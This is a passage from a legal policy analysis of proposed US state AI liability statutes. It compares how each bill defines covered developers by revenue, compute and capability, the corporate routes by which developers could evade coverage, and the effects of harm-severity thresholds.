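Both states copied the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer". In a lawsuit, the court would then ask whether the developer's estimate was reasonable, even if a better estimate would have put the model over the cost threshold. If defensible estimates run from $90 million to $130 million, a developer can choose $90 million and avoid strict liability. Drafters have better ways to protect small developers, and SB 53 does not use a cost test.

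### Company revenue

Revenue is the easiest of the four tests to check. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a court can order a private company to produce its financial records. SB 53 counts the developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so a company can't avoid the revenue threshold by training its models in a subsidiary. Inflation lowers a fixed threshold in real terms, which brings in more companies over time.

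The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million threshold to an earlier version of SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Later amendments raised it to $500 million to address industry opposition.

This reasoning is weaker for a liability statute. A transparency law makes every company it covers write reports, which burdens a startup more than Google. A liability statute costs a developer little unless its models cause harm or investors and insurers expect them to. Exempting small developers would also remove strict liability from the companies that are least able to pay damages and so already have too little reason to be careful. A revenue threshold is easier to justify if the statute requires insurance, because developers would owe premiums even if their models never caused harm.

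A revenue test would also miss a new lab that raises $5 billion and trains a frontier model for its own research but has nothing to sell yet. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists other size criteria that would cover such a lab, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. A drafter who wants a size test should borrow some of these.

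### Testing the model or the company

H 5224 and A 8833 apply their tests to the model that caused the harm. The ARCH Act applies its compute test to the developer, which must have "conducted or directed a training run" above the threshold at some point, even if that run didn't produce the harmful model. The Act puts its 10^26 threshold in square brackets, so each state that adopts the Act can choose its own number.

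Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Two years later, it releases a much better model that took only 6 × 10^25, and this model causes a catastrophe. The developer is strictly liable under the ARCH Act because of the earlier training run, but not under H 5224 or A 8833, because the new model is below their compute thresholds.

Whether this would work for Anthropic depends on whether any of its models has taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded that number. If they did, every model Anthropic makes would meet the ARCH Act's compute test.

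SB 53 regulates "frontier developers", but many of its duties cover only their models above the compute threshold. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, while the law only encourages reports about other models. SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which the liability bills don't clearly count. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also includes them. Counting these stages still wouldn't put most of the 2026 Claude models above the threshold, because according to backslashN, Anthropic's figures already include them.

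The ARCH Act's company test has two weaknesses. The Act doesn't cover a startup whose largest run took 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable its models are. Kaplan's disclosure makes this realistic, since it means a company can advance the frontier without crossing the compute threshold. The test also never lapses, so a company that made one large run in 2025 remains a frontier developer for as long as it controls a model that meets the capability test, even if hundreds of companies can eventually do the same work.

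A company test fits a catastrophe statute better than a statute that covers everyday harm. Suppose a frontier developer and a startup sell equally good small models for booking medical appointments. With a company test and no severity threshold, the frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model wrongfully cancelled someone's surgery, but the startup wouldn't. This would push customers towards the startup without making anyone safer. Under the ARCH Act the difference hardly matters, because a booking model is very unlikely to kill 100 people.

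### Rhode Island's bill without a threshold

Rhode Island's 2026 bill, H 8052, avoids the problem of outdated thresholds by setting none. It defines a developer as anyone who trains an AI system "either by training a model, or by fine-tuning an existing model". This breadth has some merit, because a patient injured by a small model is as badly off as one injured by a large model, and the human-conduct test already excludes losses that nobody wrongfully caused.

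TechNet (2026) objected in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee that the definition is too broad and would discourage people from sharing open-source models. The definition makes model creators liable for uses they cannot control, as long as the user and any intermediary were careful.

TechNet is right about people who make small changes to other people's models. A graduate student might fine-tune a free model to summarise medical notes and post it online. A clinic might test it properly and use it with care, yet a patient could die because the model left out an allergy that any competent clerk would have included. Under strict liability, the student would owe the family damages however careful she had been. She couldn't pay them, and other students would probably decide not to release their models.

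The objection is much weaker for a company that releases a frontier model. The company can't control the model once anyone can download it, which is a reason to make the company think hard before releasing it. A threshold like the one in H 5224 would exempt the student and nearly all other open-source developers but still cover the largest releases.

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act exempts accredited universities from liability whatever they do with AI. Most universities can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations today, but if that changes, the RAISE Act's wording is safer because it limits the exemption to academic research.

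H 8052 never defines "covered model", so it is also unclear who counts as a developer. The bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of "a trained covered model or covered model derivative". A company that fine-tunes models could argue that no model is "covered", so it has never done what the bill calls fine-tuning and isn't a developer. Replacing the phrase with "any artificial intelligence model" would end that argument, but it would also confirm that the student is liable.

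A company that fine-tunes a model is both a developer and an "intermediary" under the bill, and an intermediary's negligence releases developers from strict liability. If the company fine-tunes with care and the model still does wrong, the company is strictly liable. If the company's carelessness leads to the harm, developers are released, apparently including the company itself. The victim would have to prove the company's negligence under ordinary tort law. The sponsors can't have wanted to give a careless company an easier rule than a careful one. They could fix this by providing that a developer's own negligence never releases it.

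### What the model can do

A capability test directly measures what worries legislators. It is also the only one of the four that remains effective as algorithms improve, because a model with dangerous skills meets it no matter how little the model cost to train.

Under the ARCH Act, a frontier AI model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning. It must also have "capabilities sufficient that it would be capable of causing" catastrophic harm. Any modern chatbot meets the first condition. The second is circular in a lawsuit, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of it. A developer might reply that the model became dangerous only when a customer connected it to the power grid, but the Act leaves unclear whether "capabilities" covers only the model's skills or also the access people give it.

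The circularity does little harm when the question is damages after a catastrophe. To predict whether it will have to pay, a developer needs to estimate the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe, and it would need the same estimate under any strict liability rule. The Act's severity threshold and compute test already narrow its scope, so it hardly needs the word "capable" to do so.

It matters much more when the statute applies before any harm occurs. The ARCH Act lets the state attorney general seek injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. To stop a release on the ground that the model is abnormally dangerous, the attorney general would have to show that the model could cause a catastrophe even though it never has, and the Act gives the court no method for deciding this. An insurance requirement would raise the same difficulty, because neither the developer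 nor its insurer could be sure whether it applied.

The Act also excludes models designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment. But it excludes them from "high-capability AI model", a term it doesn't otherwise define, while its main liability clause applies to a "frontier AI model". The developer of a model that only designs proteins therefore couldn't be sure the exclusion applied to that clause. Using "frontier AI model" throughout would fix this.

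### Making a capability test workable

One fix is for the statute to list specific tests of skill in hacking or in planning a biological attack, and to cover any model that passes one. A developer would then know before release whether its model was covered, though not before training. The statute should not adopt the thresholds that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, which they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer became strictly liable when its model crossed a threshold the developer had set, it would have a strong reason to set the threshold high or to test the model half-heartedly.

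The government could set the levels instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories and other agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The framework argues that courts face more uncertainty about liability without such a scale. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests. In November 2026, California's government recommended independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state has also passed laws on independent verification organisations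 and on a registry of AI auditors, who could run the tests.

Another option is a single number, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. This would be simpler, but the scores are too imprecise for a sharp legal line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 152 to 158. If the line were 155, the parties could argue about which side the model was on. Scores from Anthropic's own version of the index are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*. The index also measures general ability, so a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at virology could stay below the line.

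Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which developers can measure earlier. This loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to help set common limits for AI companies. It predicts a model's strength well, but it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan thinks pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

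Whichever measure a legislature chooses, someone will have to update it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its compute thresholds from 2027. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but the final law only requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Rhode Island and New York copied SB 1047's numbers but provided no way to change them without a new act. A recent California ballot proposal would have had a new commission define the capability threshold itself (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

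Letting an agency change the threshold carries some risk, because companies will lobby the agency and its decisions could surprise developers. A statute can limit the surprise by applying each new threshold only to models released after the agency announces it. If the agency can't change the threshold, legislators would have to revise the definition faster than AI developers make it obsolete.

A sensible draft of a catastrophe statute would keep the ARCH Act's company-level compute test and add a hazard test. A developer would be liable if it or an affiliate had ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if the model that caused the harm had reached a listed hazard level before release. Under the compute test, most large developers would know early that the statute covers them. The hazard test would also cover a startup that used only 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model capable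 of shutting down a power grid.

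## Closing the routes of evasion

A developer facing strict liability has reason to structure its training runs, models and companies so that the statute doesn't apply. Some of these arrangements would cost little more than legal fees. A drafter can block most of them, but the clauses needed often also cover people the legislature would rather exempt.

### Splitting the training

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, saves it, and a month later trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither run exceeds 10^26. H 5224 and A 8833 cover a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but don't specify which runs count. A court would probably add the two together. But H 5224 has a separate rule for fine-tuning that applies only if the starting model was already covered, so the company could argue that its second run was fine-tuning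 of an uncovered model. The ARCH Act is open to a similar argument because it refers to "a training run" above the threshold.

SB 53 largely closes this route by including later fine-tuning in its compute total. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the total also includes compute used for any other material modification "the developer applies" to the model. Copying this rule would add very little burden, since a company can easily record the compute it uses on its own model.

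The rule works less well if two companies split the training, with one doing the first run and the other the second, and neither using enough compute to cross the threshold alone. The finished model may well count as a frontier model under SB 53, but neither company would be a "frontier developer" unless it had itself used, or intended to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. SB 53 pools the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute, so this gap remains even if the two companies belong to the same group.

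The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's transparency law, has the same counting rule but defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Under that definition, the two companies could count as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. None of the liability drafts includes this definition, and all of them should. The phrase would create some uncertainty for labs that merely share safety research, but a drafter could avoid this by limiting it to companies that agree to train a model together.

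A company could also train two separate models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, one for code and one for biology, and sell them through a single interface. A rule that added their compute together would also catch a business that runs twenty small models for different small jobs. The statute should probably leave this route open, because the developer ends up with two weaker models instead of one strong one, and a hazard test would still cover either model if it were dangerous enough.

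### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, never release it, and use it to train a model of 5 × 10^25 operations that it sells. SB 53's counting rule doesn't cover this, because the developer has made a new model with its own weights rather than modified the large one. For the same reason, the rule doesn't cover training on synthetic data, meaning text that the large model writes for the purpose. Under H 5224 and A 8833, the developer would not be strictly liable for harm the smaller model causes.

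In the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the New York State Senate tried to prevent evasion through distillation by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed that clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

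A liability drafter could still borrow the 2025 wording, but it needs repairs:

- It covers only "supervised" learning. A developer might escape by having the large model grade the small model's answers and training the small one by reward.
- The new model must be smaller and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model that matches the larger one only in virology might not qualify.
- The $5 million floor will age badly. If compute needs keep falling sixfold a year, a $100 million training run costs less than $5 million after about 20 months.

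A narrow rule would make the developer of a covered model strictly liable for any general-purpose model that it or an affiliate trains on the covered model's outputs or feedback. This would close the route for the companies most likely to use it, without catching a shop that trains a customer service bot on a few thousand examples from a frontier model. Removing the floor altogether would catch that shop. A clause about AI-written training data in general would be worse, because anyone who trains on web pages uses some.

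The ARCH Act already covers the developer in this example because of its earlier run of 3 × 10^26 operations. It also includes distillation in what the Future of Life Institute calls the "chain of development", the sequence of frontier developers that contributed to a harmful model. This applies whether or not the original developer agreed to the distillation. If a rival secretly collects millions of answers from a chatbot and uses them to train a dangerous imitation, the chatbot's developer could owe damages, unless its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. That liability gives chatbot developers a reason to watch for mass copying, but the rival would owe nothing under the Act if it had never made a run above 10^26 operations. The Act should treat anyone who distils a frontier model without permission as a frontier developer too.

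### Fine-tuned copies that fit no definition

Under Rhode Island's 2025 bill H 5224, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model counts as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It counts as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost no more than $1 million. A copy that cost $5 million to fine-tune fits neither definition.

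The gap is wider than those dollar figures suggest, because a new covered model must meet both conditions. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million:

| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations | Status under H 5224 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | Up to 10^24 | Derivative |
| Between $1 million and $30 million | Between 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 | Neither |
| $30 million or more | 3 × 10^25 or more | New covered model |

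The original developer could also use the gap by spending $5 million to fine-tune its own model before release, then arguing that the product is no longer a covered model. Developers already fine-tune their models before release, so they wouldn't have to change what they do. A court would probably treat that work as part of the original training, but a victim shouldn't have to litigate the point.

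Rhode Island's wording looks like a failed attempt to fix SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Under that bill, a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out all the cheap copies. Rhode Island reversed the cost condition and lowered the figure, which brought in the cheap copies but left out those that cost more than the new figure and still fell below the compute threshold.

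A victim's one good reply is that H 5224 also lists a copy of a covered model "that has been combined with other software", which describes nearly every model in use. But that line appears outside the numbered list of derivatives, apparently by mistake, and reading it that broadly would make the $1 million limit pointless.

The simplest fix is to define a derivative as any copy of a covered model, regardless of how much it has been changed or what the changes cost. The original developer could then still be liable for copies that others have altered heavily, although H 5224 already releases the developer if the company that altered the model could have anticipated the harmful conduct. If the legislature wants responsibility to pass to the fine-tuner at some point, it should use the same number in both definitions.

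A 8833, the New York State Assembly's bill, has no derivative clause. It mentions fine-tuners only as intermediaries whose intentions or expectations can release the developer from liability. Victims could argue that this mention would make little sense if fine-tuning always took a model outside the bill. A developer would answer that Rhode Island's nearly identical bill, introduced four months earlier, had a derivative clause and that New York's sponsor left it out. Adding a sentence that says modified copies remain covered would end the dispute.

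### Training in a subsidiary

A parent company worth $100 billion could set up a subsidiary with $50 million, lend it chips and have it train a model. H 5224 and A 8833 define the developer as whoever performs the initial training, which here would be the subsidiary. If the model did $10 billion of damage, the victims would collect half a cent on the dollar, and the subsidiary would have had little reason to be careful.

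Ordinary company law protects the parent. *Corporate Family Matters* (Chatman, 2021) describes American corporate groups as webs of legally separate companies whose relationships are not acknowledged by any statutory scheme in corporate law. To reach the parent's money, a victim must persuade a court to ignore that separation, or "pierce the corporate veil". Courts usually require near-total control by the parent plus fraud or a similar abuse. Underfunding the subsidiary is seldom enough on its own. The Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 146* would write the elements of veil-piercing into statute.

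SB 1047 set a lower bar. It told courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if the affiliates had "purposely and unreasonably" structured the group to limit liability and if the structure would frustrate recovery. The first condition weakens the clause, because any large company can produce tax or financing reasons for its structure. Without that condition, the clause would apply whenever the structure left victims unpaid.

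The ARCH Act covers a parent that controls its subsidiary through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. This resembles the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who should pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The Court held that a parent isn't liable just because it controls the subsidiary that owns a plant, but is liable as an operator if it manages or directs the plant's pollution-related work itself. The Court also presumed that executives who work for both companies act for the subsidiary when they run its plant.

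This test would be a poor fit for AI. A parent that appoints the subsidiary's board, sets its budget and takes its profits can escape liability by leaving daily decisions to the subsidiary's managers. A parent that sends its own safety staff to supervise every training run might have to pay, while one that doesn't supervise the runs wouldn't. Victims could argue that a parent which ordered and paid for the run had "directed" it, a word the ARCH Act also uses, but the statute shouldn't reward a parent for neglecting safety.

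Ownership and the power to control are a better basis. SB 53's definition of an affiliate includes any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. SB 53 uses this definition only to add up revenue, but a liability statute could use it to make the parent pay. The definition needs careful wording. The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines an affiliate as a company linked to another by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly.

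A broad control test can also reach too far. If an investment fund controls both an AI startup and a chain of dental clinics, the clinics are affiliates of the startup and could owe damages for harm caused by its model. The clause should cover controlling parent companies and any sister company that funds, supplies or profits from the AI work.

The statute could also require a parent guarantee or minimum capital before training starts. A parent guarantee is a binding promise to pay the subsidiary's liabilities, so the victim would not have to prove that the parent controlled the subsidiary. It is worthless if the parent is itself a shell. A minimum capital rule would require the subsidiary to hold its own funds, say $5 billion, which would pay half the damages in the example. If investors expect a return 8 percentage points higher than that money earns in safe assets, the rule costs $400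 million a year, which would keep out many new labs. Compulsory insurance might cost less. Making parents liable costs a solvent group nothing until it expects harm, so it should be the default. The statute should require a guarantee or minimum capital only where no solvent parent exists.

A developer might instead sell the finished model to a shell company. This would not help it under H 5224 or A 8833, because whoever trained the model remains its developer. The ARCH Act is less clear because it requires the same person to have made the large training run and to develop, maintain or control a frontier model. It may therefore cover neither a seller that no longer has a frontier model nor a buyer that never made such a run. Under New York's 2025 text, a buyer of all the intellectual property rights became the developer in place of the seller. A liability statute should make the buyer liable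 without releasing the seller. New York's 2026 text also requires large developers to disclose their main owners and to update the filing whenever a model is transferred, which would help victims find out who is behind a shell company. But the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, plus any fees the developer owes.

### Passing the risk to small independent companies

A control test doesn't cover a developer that passes risky work to a company it doesn't control. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines this problem in jobs that expose workers to disease. The damages can be enormous, but illness may appear years after exposure, so a large company can pass the hazardous tasks to a small one that may have closed or run out of money by the time workers sue. The paper's regression analysis covers small firms' entry into the US economy between 1967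 and 1980. In a book chapter on the same work, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

This is indirect evidence of evasion. Firms enter an industry for many reasons, and counting new ones doesn't show that they took over dangerous work from larger firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared accidental toxic releases across American states and over time, as liability laws for hazardous waste varied. It casts some doubt on the pattern, because small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability without necessarily growing in number.

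The same study found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. This result is somewhat fragile because it appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution also influenced which states adopted the rule. Still, it suggests that a strict liability statute can reduce harm even if some small firms escape its incentives.

Evasion of this kind should be harder in frontier AI. A small firm can handle solvents with little equipment, but it can't train a model with 10^26 operations unless somebody else supplies the money or the chips. Many AI harms, such as cyberattacks, would also come to light within days, before the firm could quietly close. A developer could more easily pass on the cheaper steps, such as by having a tiny contractor fine-tune a model for hacking or run the developer's riskiest agents. For the training itself, a drafter could define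 a model's developer to include anyone who pays for most of the compute in return for rights in the model. Without the condition about rights, ordinary cloud providers and lenders would be liable for their customers' models.

### Using a university as a partner

The ARCH Act's exemption for universities opens another route. A company that has never made a run above 10^26 could pay a university to make one and take an exclusive licence to the model. The company would say that it neither conducted nor directed the run, and the university would rely on its exemption.

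That exemption may be narrow, because an exempt party must not be "the same person" as a frontier developer in the chain of development, or share managerial control with one. Read literally, this condition removes a university's exemption if it trains a frontier model. A court would probably reject that reading, because the exemption would then protect only universities that were never liable under the Act.

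New York's 2026 text exempts colleges only for academic research, but it exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research, without that restriction. The unrestricted exemption does little harm in a transparency law, but in a liability statute it could encourage companies to train their models through the consortium.

An exemption for academic research should also end once anyone offers the model commercially. Whoever holds the commercial rights would then count as its developer. Some companies might fund less university research as a result. If a model escaped from a university lab before any commercial release, anyone it harmed would still have to prove negligence. A legislature worried about such escapes should drop the exemption altogether.

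### A checklist for drafters

A drafter can test a definition by asking who would be strictly liable in each of these cases and whether that party could pay, assuming the harm meets the statute's other conditions.

| Test case | H 5224 (Rhode Island, 2025) | A 8833 (New York, 2025) | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 | Probably the company | Probably the company | Unclear |
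| Two independent companies make one run each | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless one directed both runs and a court adds them together |
| A developer sells only a small model distilled from its 3 × 10^26 model | Nobody | Nobody | The developer |
| An outsider spends $5 million fine-tuning a frontier model | Possibly nobody | Unclear | The original developer |
| A subsidiary with $50 million trains the model and its parent stays out of daily decisions | Only the subsidiary | Only the subsidiary | The subsidiary, and the parent only if it "directed" the run |
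| The developer sells the model to an empty company before release | The seller | The seller | Unclear |
| A university trains the model for a company that has never made a large run | The university | The university | Possibly nobody |

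## Setting how severe the harm must be

A statute can set a minimum level of harm, below which a developer owes nothing even if it meets every definition. The Rhode Island and New York bills set no minimum. H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's 2025 bill, covers any injury that counts as "actual harm" in a negligence case, even if an AI agent ruins only an $800 laptop. Few people would sue over a laptop because an expert witness on AI costs far more, but a class action could combine thousands of such claims.

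The Rhode Island General Assembly's 2026 bill, H 8052, covers "all injuries" and drops the words "actual harm", which appeared in the 2025 bill, H 5224. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, looks around and leaves, the stranger has lost nothing. H 5224 would exclude that case, but under H 8052 a court would have to decide whether the stranger was injured. Drafters should restore the 2025 wording.

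The ARCH Act applies only to catastrophes. Its numbers resemble those in three other texts, which use them for different purposes.

| Text | People | Property damage | What the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H 5224, H 8052, A 8833 | No minimum | No minimum | No threshold |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Which harms developers had to take reasonable care to prevent |
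| SB 53 (California, enacted 2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Which risks developers must assess |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, as introduced in 2026) | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | Which harms developers are shielded from |
| ARCH Act (model bill, 2026) | 100 dead, or 500 seriously injured | More than $1 billion | When strict liability begins |

The ARCH Act also applies to a "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure, whatever the number of victims. Stanciuc and Wu mention no minimum in their accounts of Trahan's CLAIM Act.

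SB 53 and SB 3444 add deaths and serious injuries together, but the ARCH Act counts them separately. An accident that kills 99 people, seriously injures 499 and destroys $900 million of property isn't a catastrophe under the ARCH Act unless it also disrupts critical infrastructure, but a fire that destroys $1.01 billion of empty warehouses is. A drafter could fix this by dividing each harm by its limit, adding the results and applying the statute when the total is at least one. The accident would score 0.99 + 0.998 + 0.9, or about 2.9.

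The Act should also adopt SB 53's rule that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. A hack that does little damage itself can still cost shareholders $2 billion if it takes 1% off the value of a $200 billion company.

### What the threshold leaves out

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of causing $900 million in property damage and a 0.5% chance of causing $1.1 billion. The expected annual harm is $18 million from the first risk and $5.5 million from the second, or $23.5 million in total. Under a $1 billion threshold, the developer is liable for only $5.5 million of this, less than a quarter.

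Suppose a safeguard costing $6 million a year would halve the chance of the smaller harm. It would prevent $9 million of expected harm but save the developer nothing under the ARCH Act. The developer might still install it, because the Future of Life Institute's text preserves negligence claims and a court might treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care. If no court would, the developer has no legal reason to pay for it.

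The threshold also excludes the harms for which liability works best. Strict liability would give a developer with $2 billion to lose the right incentive for harms up to $2 billion, because it could pay for them in full. The ARCH Act's property threshold excludes the lower half of that range. Without insurance, a startup worth $500 million could never pay in full for property damage large enough to meet the threshold.

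### The hundredth death

Under a threshold of this kind, liability jumps from nothing to the full amount of the loss once the threshold is reached. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, a developer whose model kills 99 people owes nothing under the ARCH Act, and one whose model kills 100 owes $1 billion. The hundredth death therefore adds $1 billion to the developer's liability, while the next adds $10 million.

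This can direct safety spending to the wrong place. Consider two equally likely disasters and a safeguard for each:

- The first disaster would kill 150 people, and its safeguard would cut the toll to 95. This saves 55 lives, and the developer's bill under the Act falls from $1.5 billion to nothing.
- The second disaster would kill 95 people, and its safeguard would cut the toll to 10. This saves 85 lives, but the developer owes nothing under the Act either way.

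If the two safeguards cost the same and the developer will pay for only one, the Act gives it more reason to choose the first, even though the second would save 30 more lives.

The cliff would also distort lawsuits. If 99 deaths were proven, $1 billion would depend on whether one more patient died of a model's mistake or of an existing heart condition, and both sides would spend heavily on that dispute.

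In practice the cliff is less sharp, because developers can't predict a death toll precisely. A developer that expects roughly 95 deaths also has to consider the chance of 110. But this uncertainty doesn't help with harms that are nearly certain to stay small, such as an agent emptying one company's bank account.

### Illinois and the cliff in reverse

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would reduce developers' liability once harm passes the threshold. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it, the bill exempts developers from liability for "critical harms" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer generally must have published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report. A critical harm must meet the figures in the table and result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological,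 radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

Suppose a developer meets the publication rules but carelessly releases an agent, which then kills 99 people through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer owes $990 million under ordinary negligence law. If the agent had killed one more person, the developer would owe nothing. Its lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue that more people had died or been seriously injured.

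In the earlier example with two risks, SB 3444 could remove liability for the $1.1 billion harm and leave negligence law in place for the $900 million one. This is hard to defend because a legislature should most want to prevent the larger harm. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cunningham wrote in April 2026 that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability.

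### The case for a threshold

The legal argument is that strict liability should be reserved for unusually dangerous activities. Gilrein (2026), writing to Rhode Island legislators for TechNet, objected that H 8052 applies strict liability to a general-purpose technology used in nearly every sector of the economy. The ARCH Act avoids much of this objection by limiting strict liability to the harms that make frontier AI seem abnormally dangerous.

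Strict liability at common law doesn't require a minimum amount of damage. A quarry has to pay even if its blasting cracks only a single window. The law does limit the kind of harm, however. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, strict liability doesn't apply, because the danger of explosives had nothing to do with the injury. The doctrine is therefore a better basis for limiting the type of harm than for limiting its size.

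A severity threshold also protects ordinary products. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) pointed out that many products contain several AI models from different teams. A compute threshold would exempt most small models from the statute, but frontier models also run inside hotel booking sites and customer service tools. A severity threshold would spare frontier developers from strict liability for minor harms, such as a wrongly cancelled hotel room.

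The third argument is that a bill limited to catastrophes is easier to pass. The evidence for this is thin. Rhode Island's bills have no threshold and haven't passed, while California enacted SB 53, which has one. But SB 53 is a transparency law, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also had a threshold.

AI companies have at least accepted similar numbers for other purposes. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that also used a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that accepts a threshold for blocking a model may not accept the same one for strict liability.

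### Losing the small cases

The best argument against a threshold, apart from the incentive problem, is that courts and insurers learn from small cases. If five developers each have an independent 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, one will happen about every 40 years on average, so a statute limited to catastrophes would add little to the few precedents that Eastland found. The first judge to interpret it might have thousands of families awaiting the ruling.

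Insurers would have the same difficulty. Gilrein complained that liability under H 8052 would be hard to predict or insure against. A threshold makes prediction harder in one respect, because it reduces the number of claims. Insurers can price car insurance partly because they have seen many claims. With no claims under the statute, they would have to guess at the premium.

Incident reports can replace some of this information. Developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services if losing control of a frontier model causes even one death or bodily injury, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summary is anonymised and aggregated. An insurer would learn little from the summary about a particular developer or about what a court would award.

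Small cases are more informative about large ones when the two are similar. An agent's break-in at a dentist's network is useful evidence about the risk to hospitals, but a chatbot's bad advice about a sprained ankle is almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A statute could also allow punitive damages for small harms that signal much larger ones, but only if it covers those small harms.

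### Counting deaths over twelve months

The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries either from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve months. The second method is useful because, if a model recommends a fatal drug dose in 60 hospitals, its developer could otherwise argue that this was 60 incidents with one death each. SB 53 covers only risks of a "single incident", so a developer could make that argument under it.

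But the Act doesn't require the deaths to have anything in common. If a developer's models caused 40 deaths from wrong drug doses, 35 from road crashes and 25 from a factory accident, these would together count as one catastrophe. A company with 500 million users would reach the threshold if its models caused one death a year for every five million users. A rival with equally safe models but 50 million users would cause ten deaths a year and owe nothing under the Act, so the first company would be liable only because it is larger.

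Counting deaths over twelve months can also leave out steady harm. Eight deaths a month is 96 in any twelve months, so a developer could cause 480 deaths over five years without reaching the threshold.

A better rule would add up deaths and injuries only if they share a cause, such as the same flaw in a model or the same attack, and would drop the twelve-month limit. In the hospital example, all 60 deaths would count together however long they took. The rule should also add up harm from affiliated companies' models. The Act counts only harm from the models of "a single frontier AI developer", so two sister companies could argue for separate counts.

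The existing text has two further problems. First, the count includes any AI model the developer controls, but the liability clause covers only harm from frontier models. If a small driving model caused the 35 road deaths, it is unclear whether the developer would have to pay for them, even if they helped reach the threshold. Second, the property clause adds up damage over twelve months without specifying whose models count. Its opening words refer to "an AI model", so two models from one developer that each did $600 million of damage might not qualify.

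### Who can sue, and when

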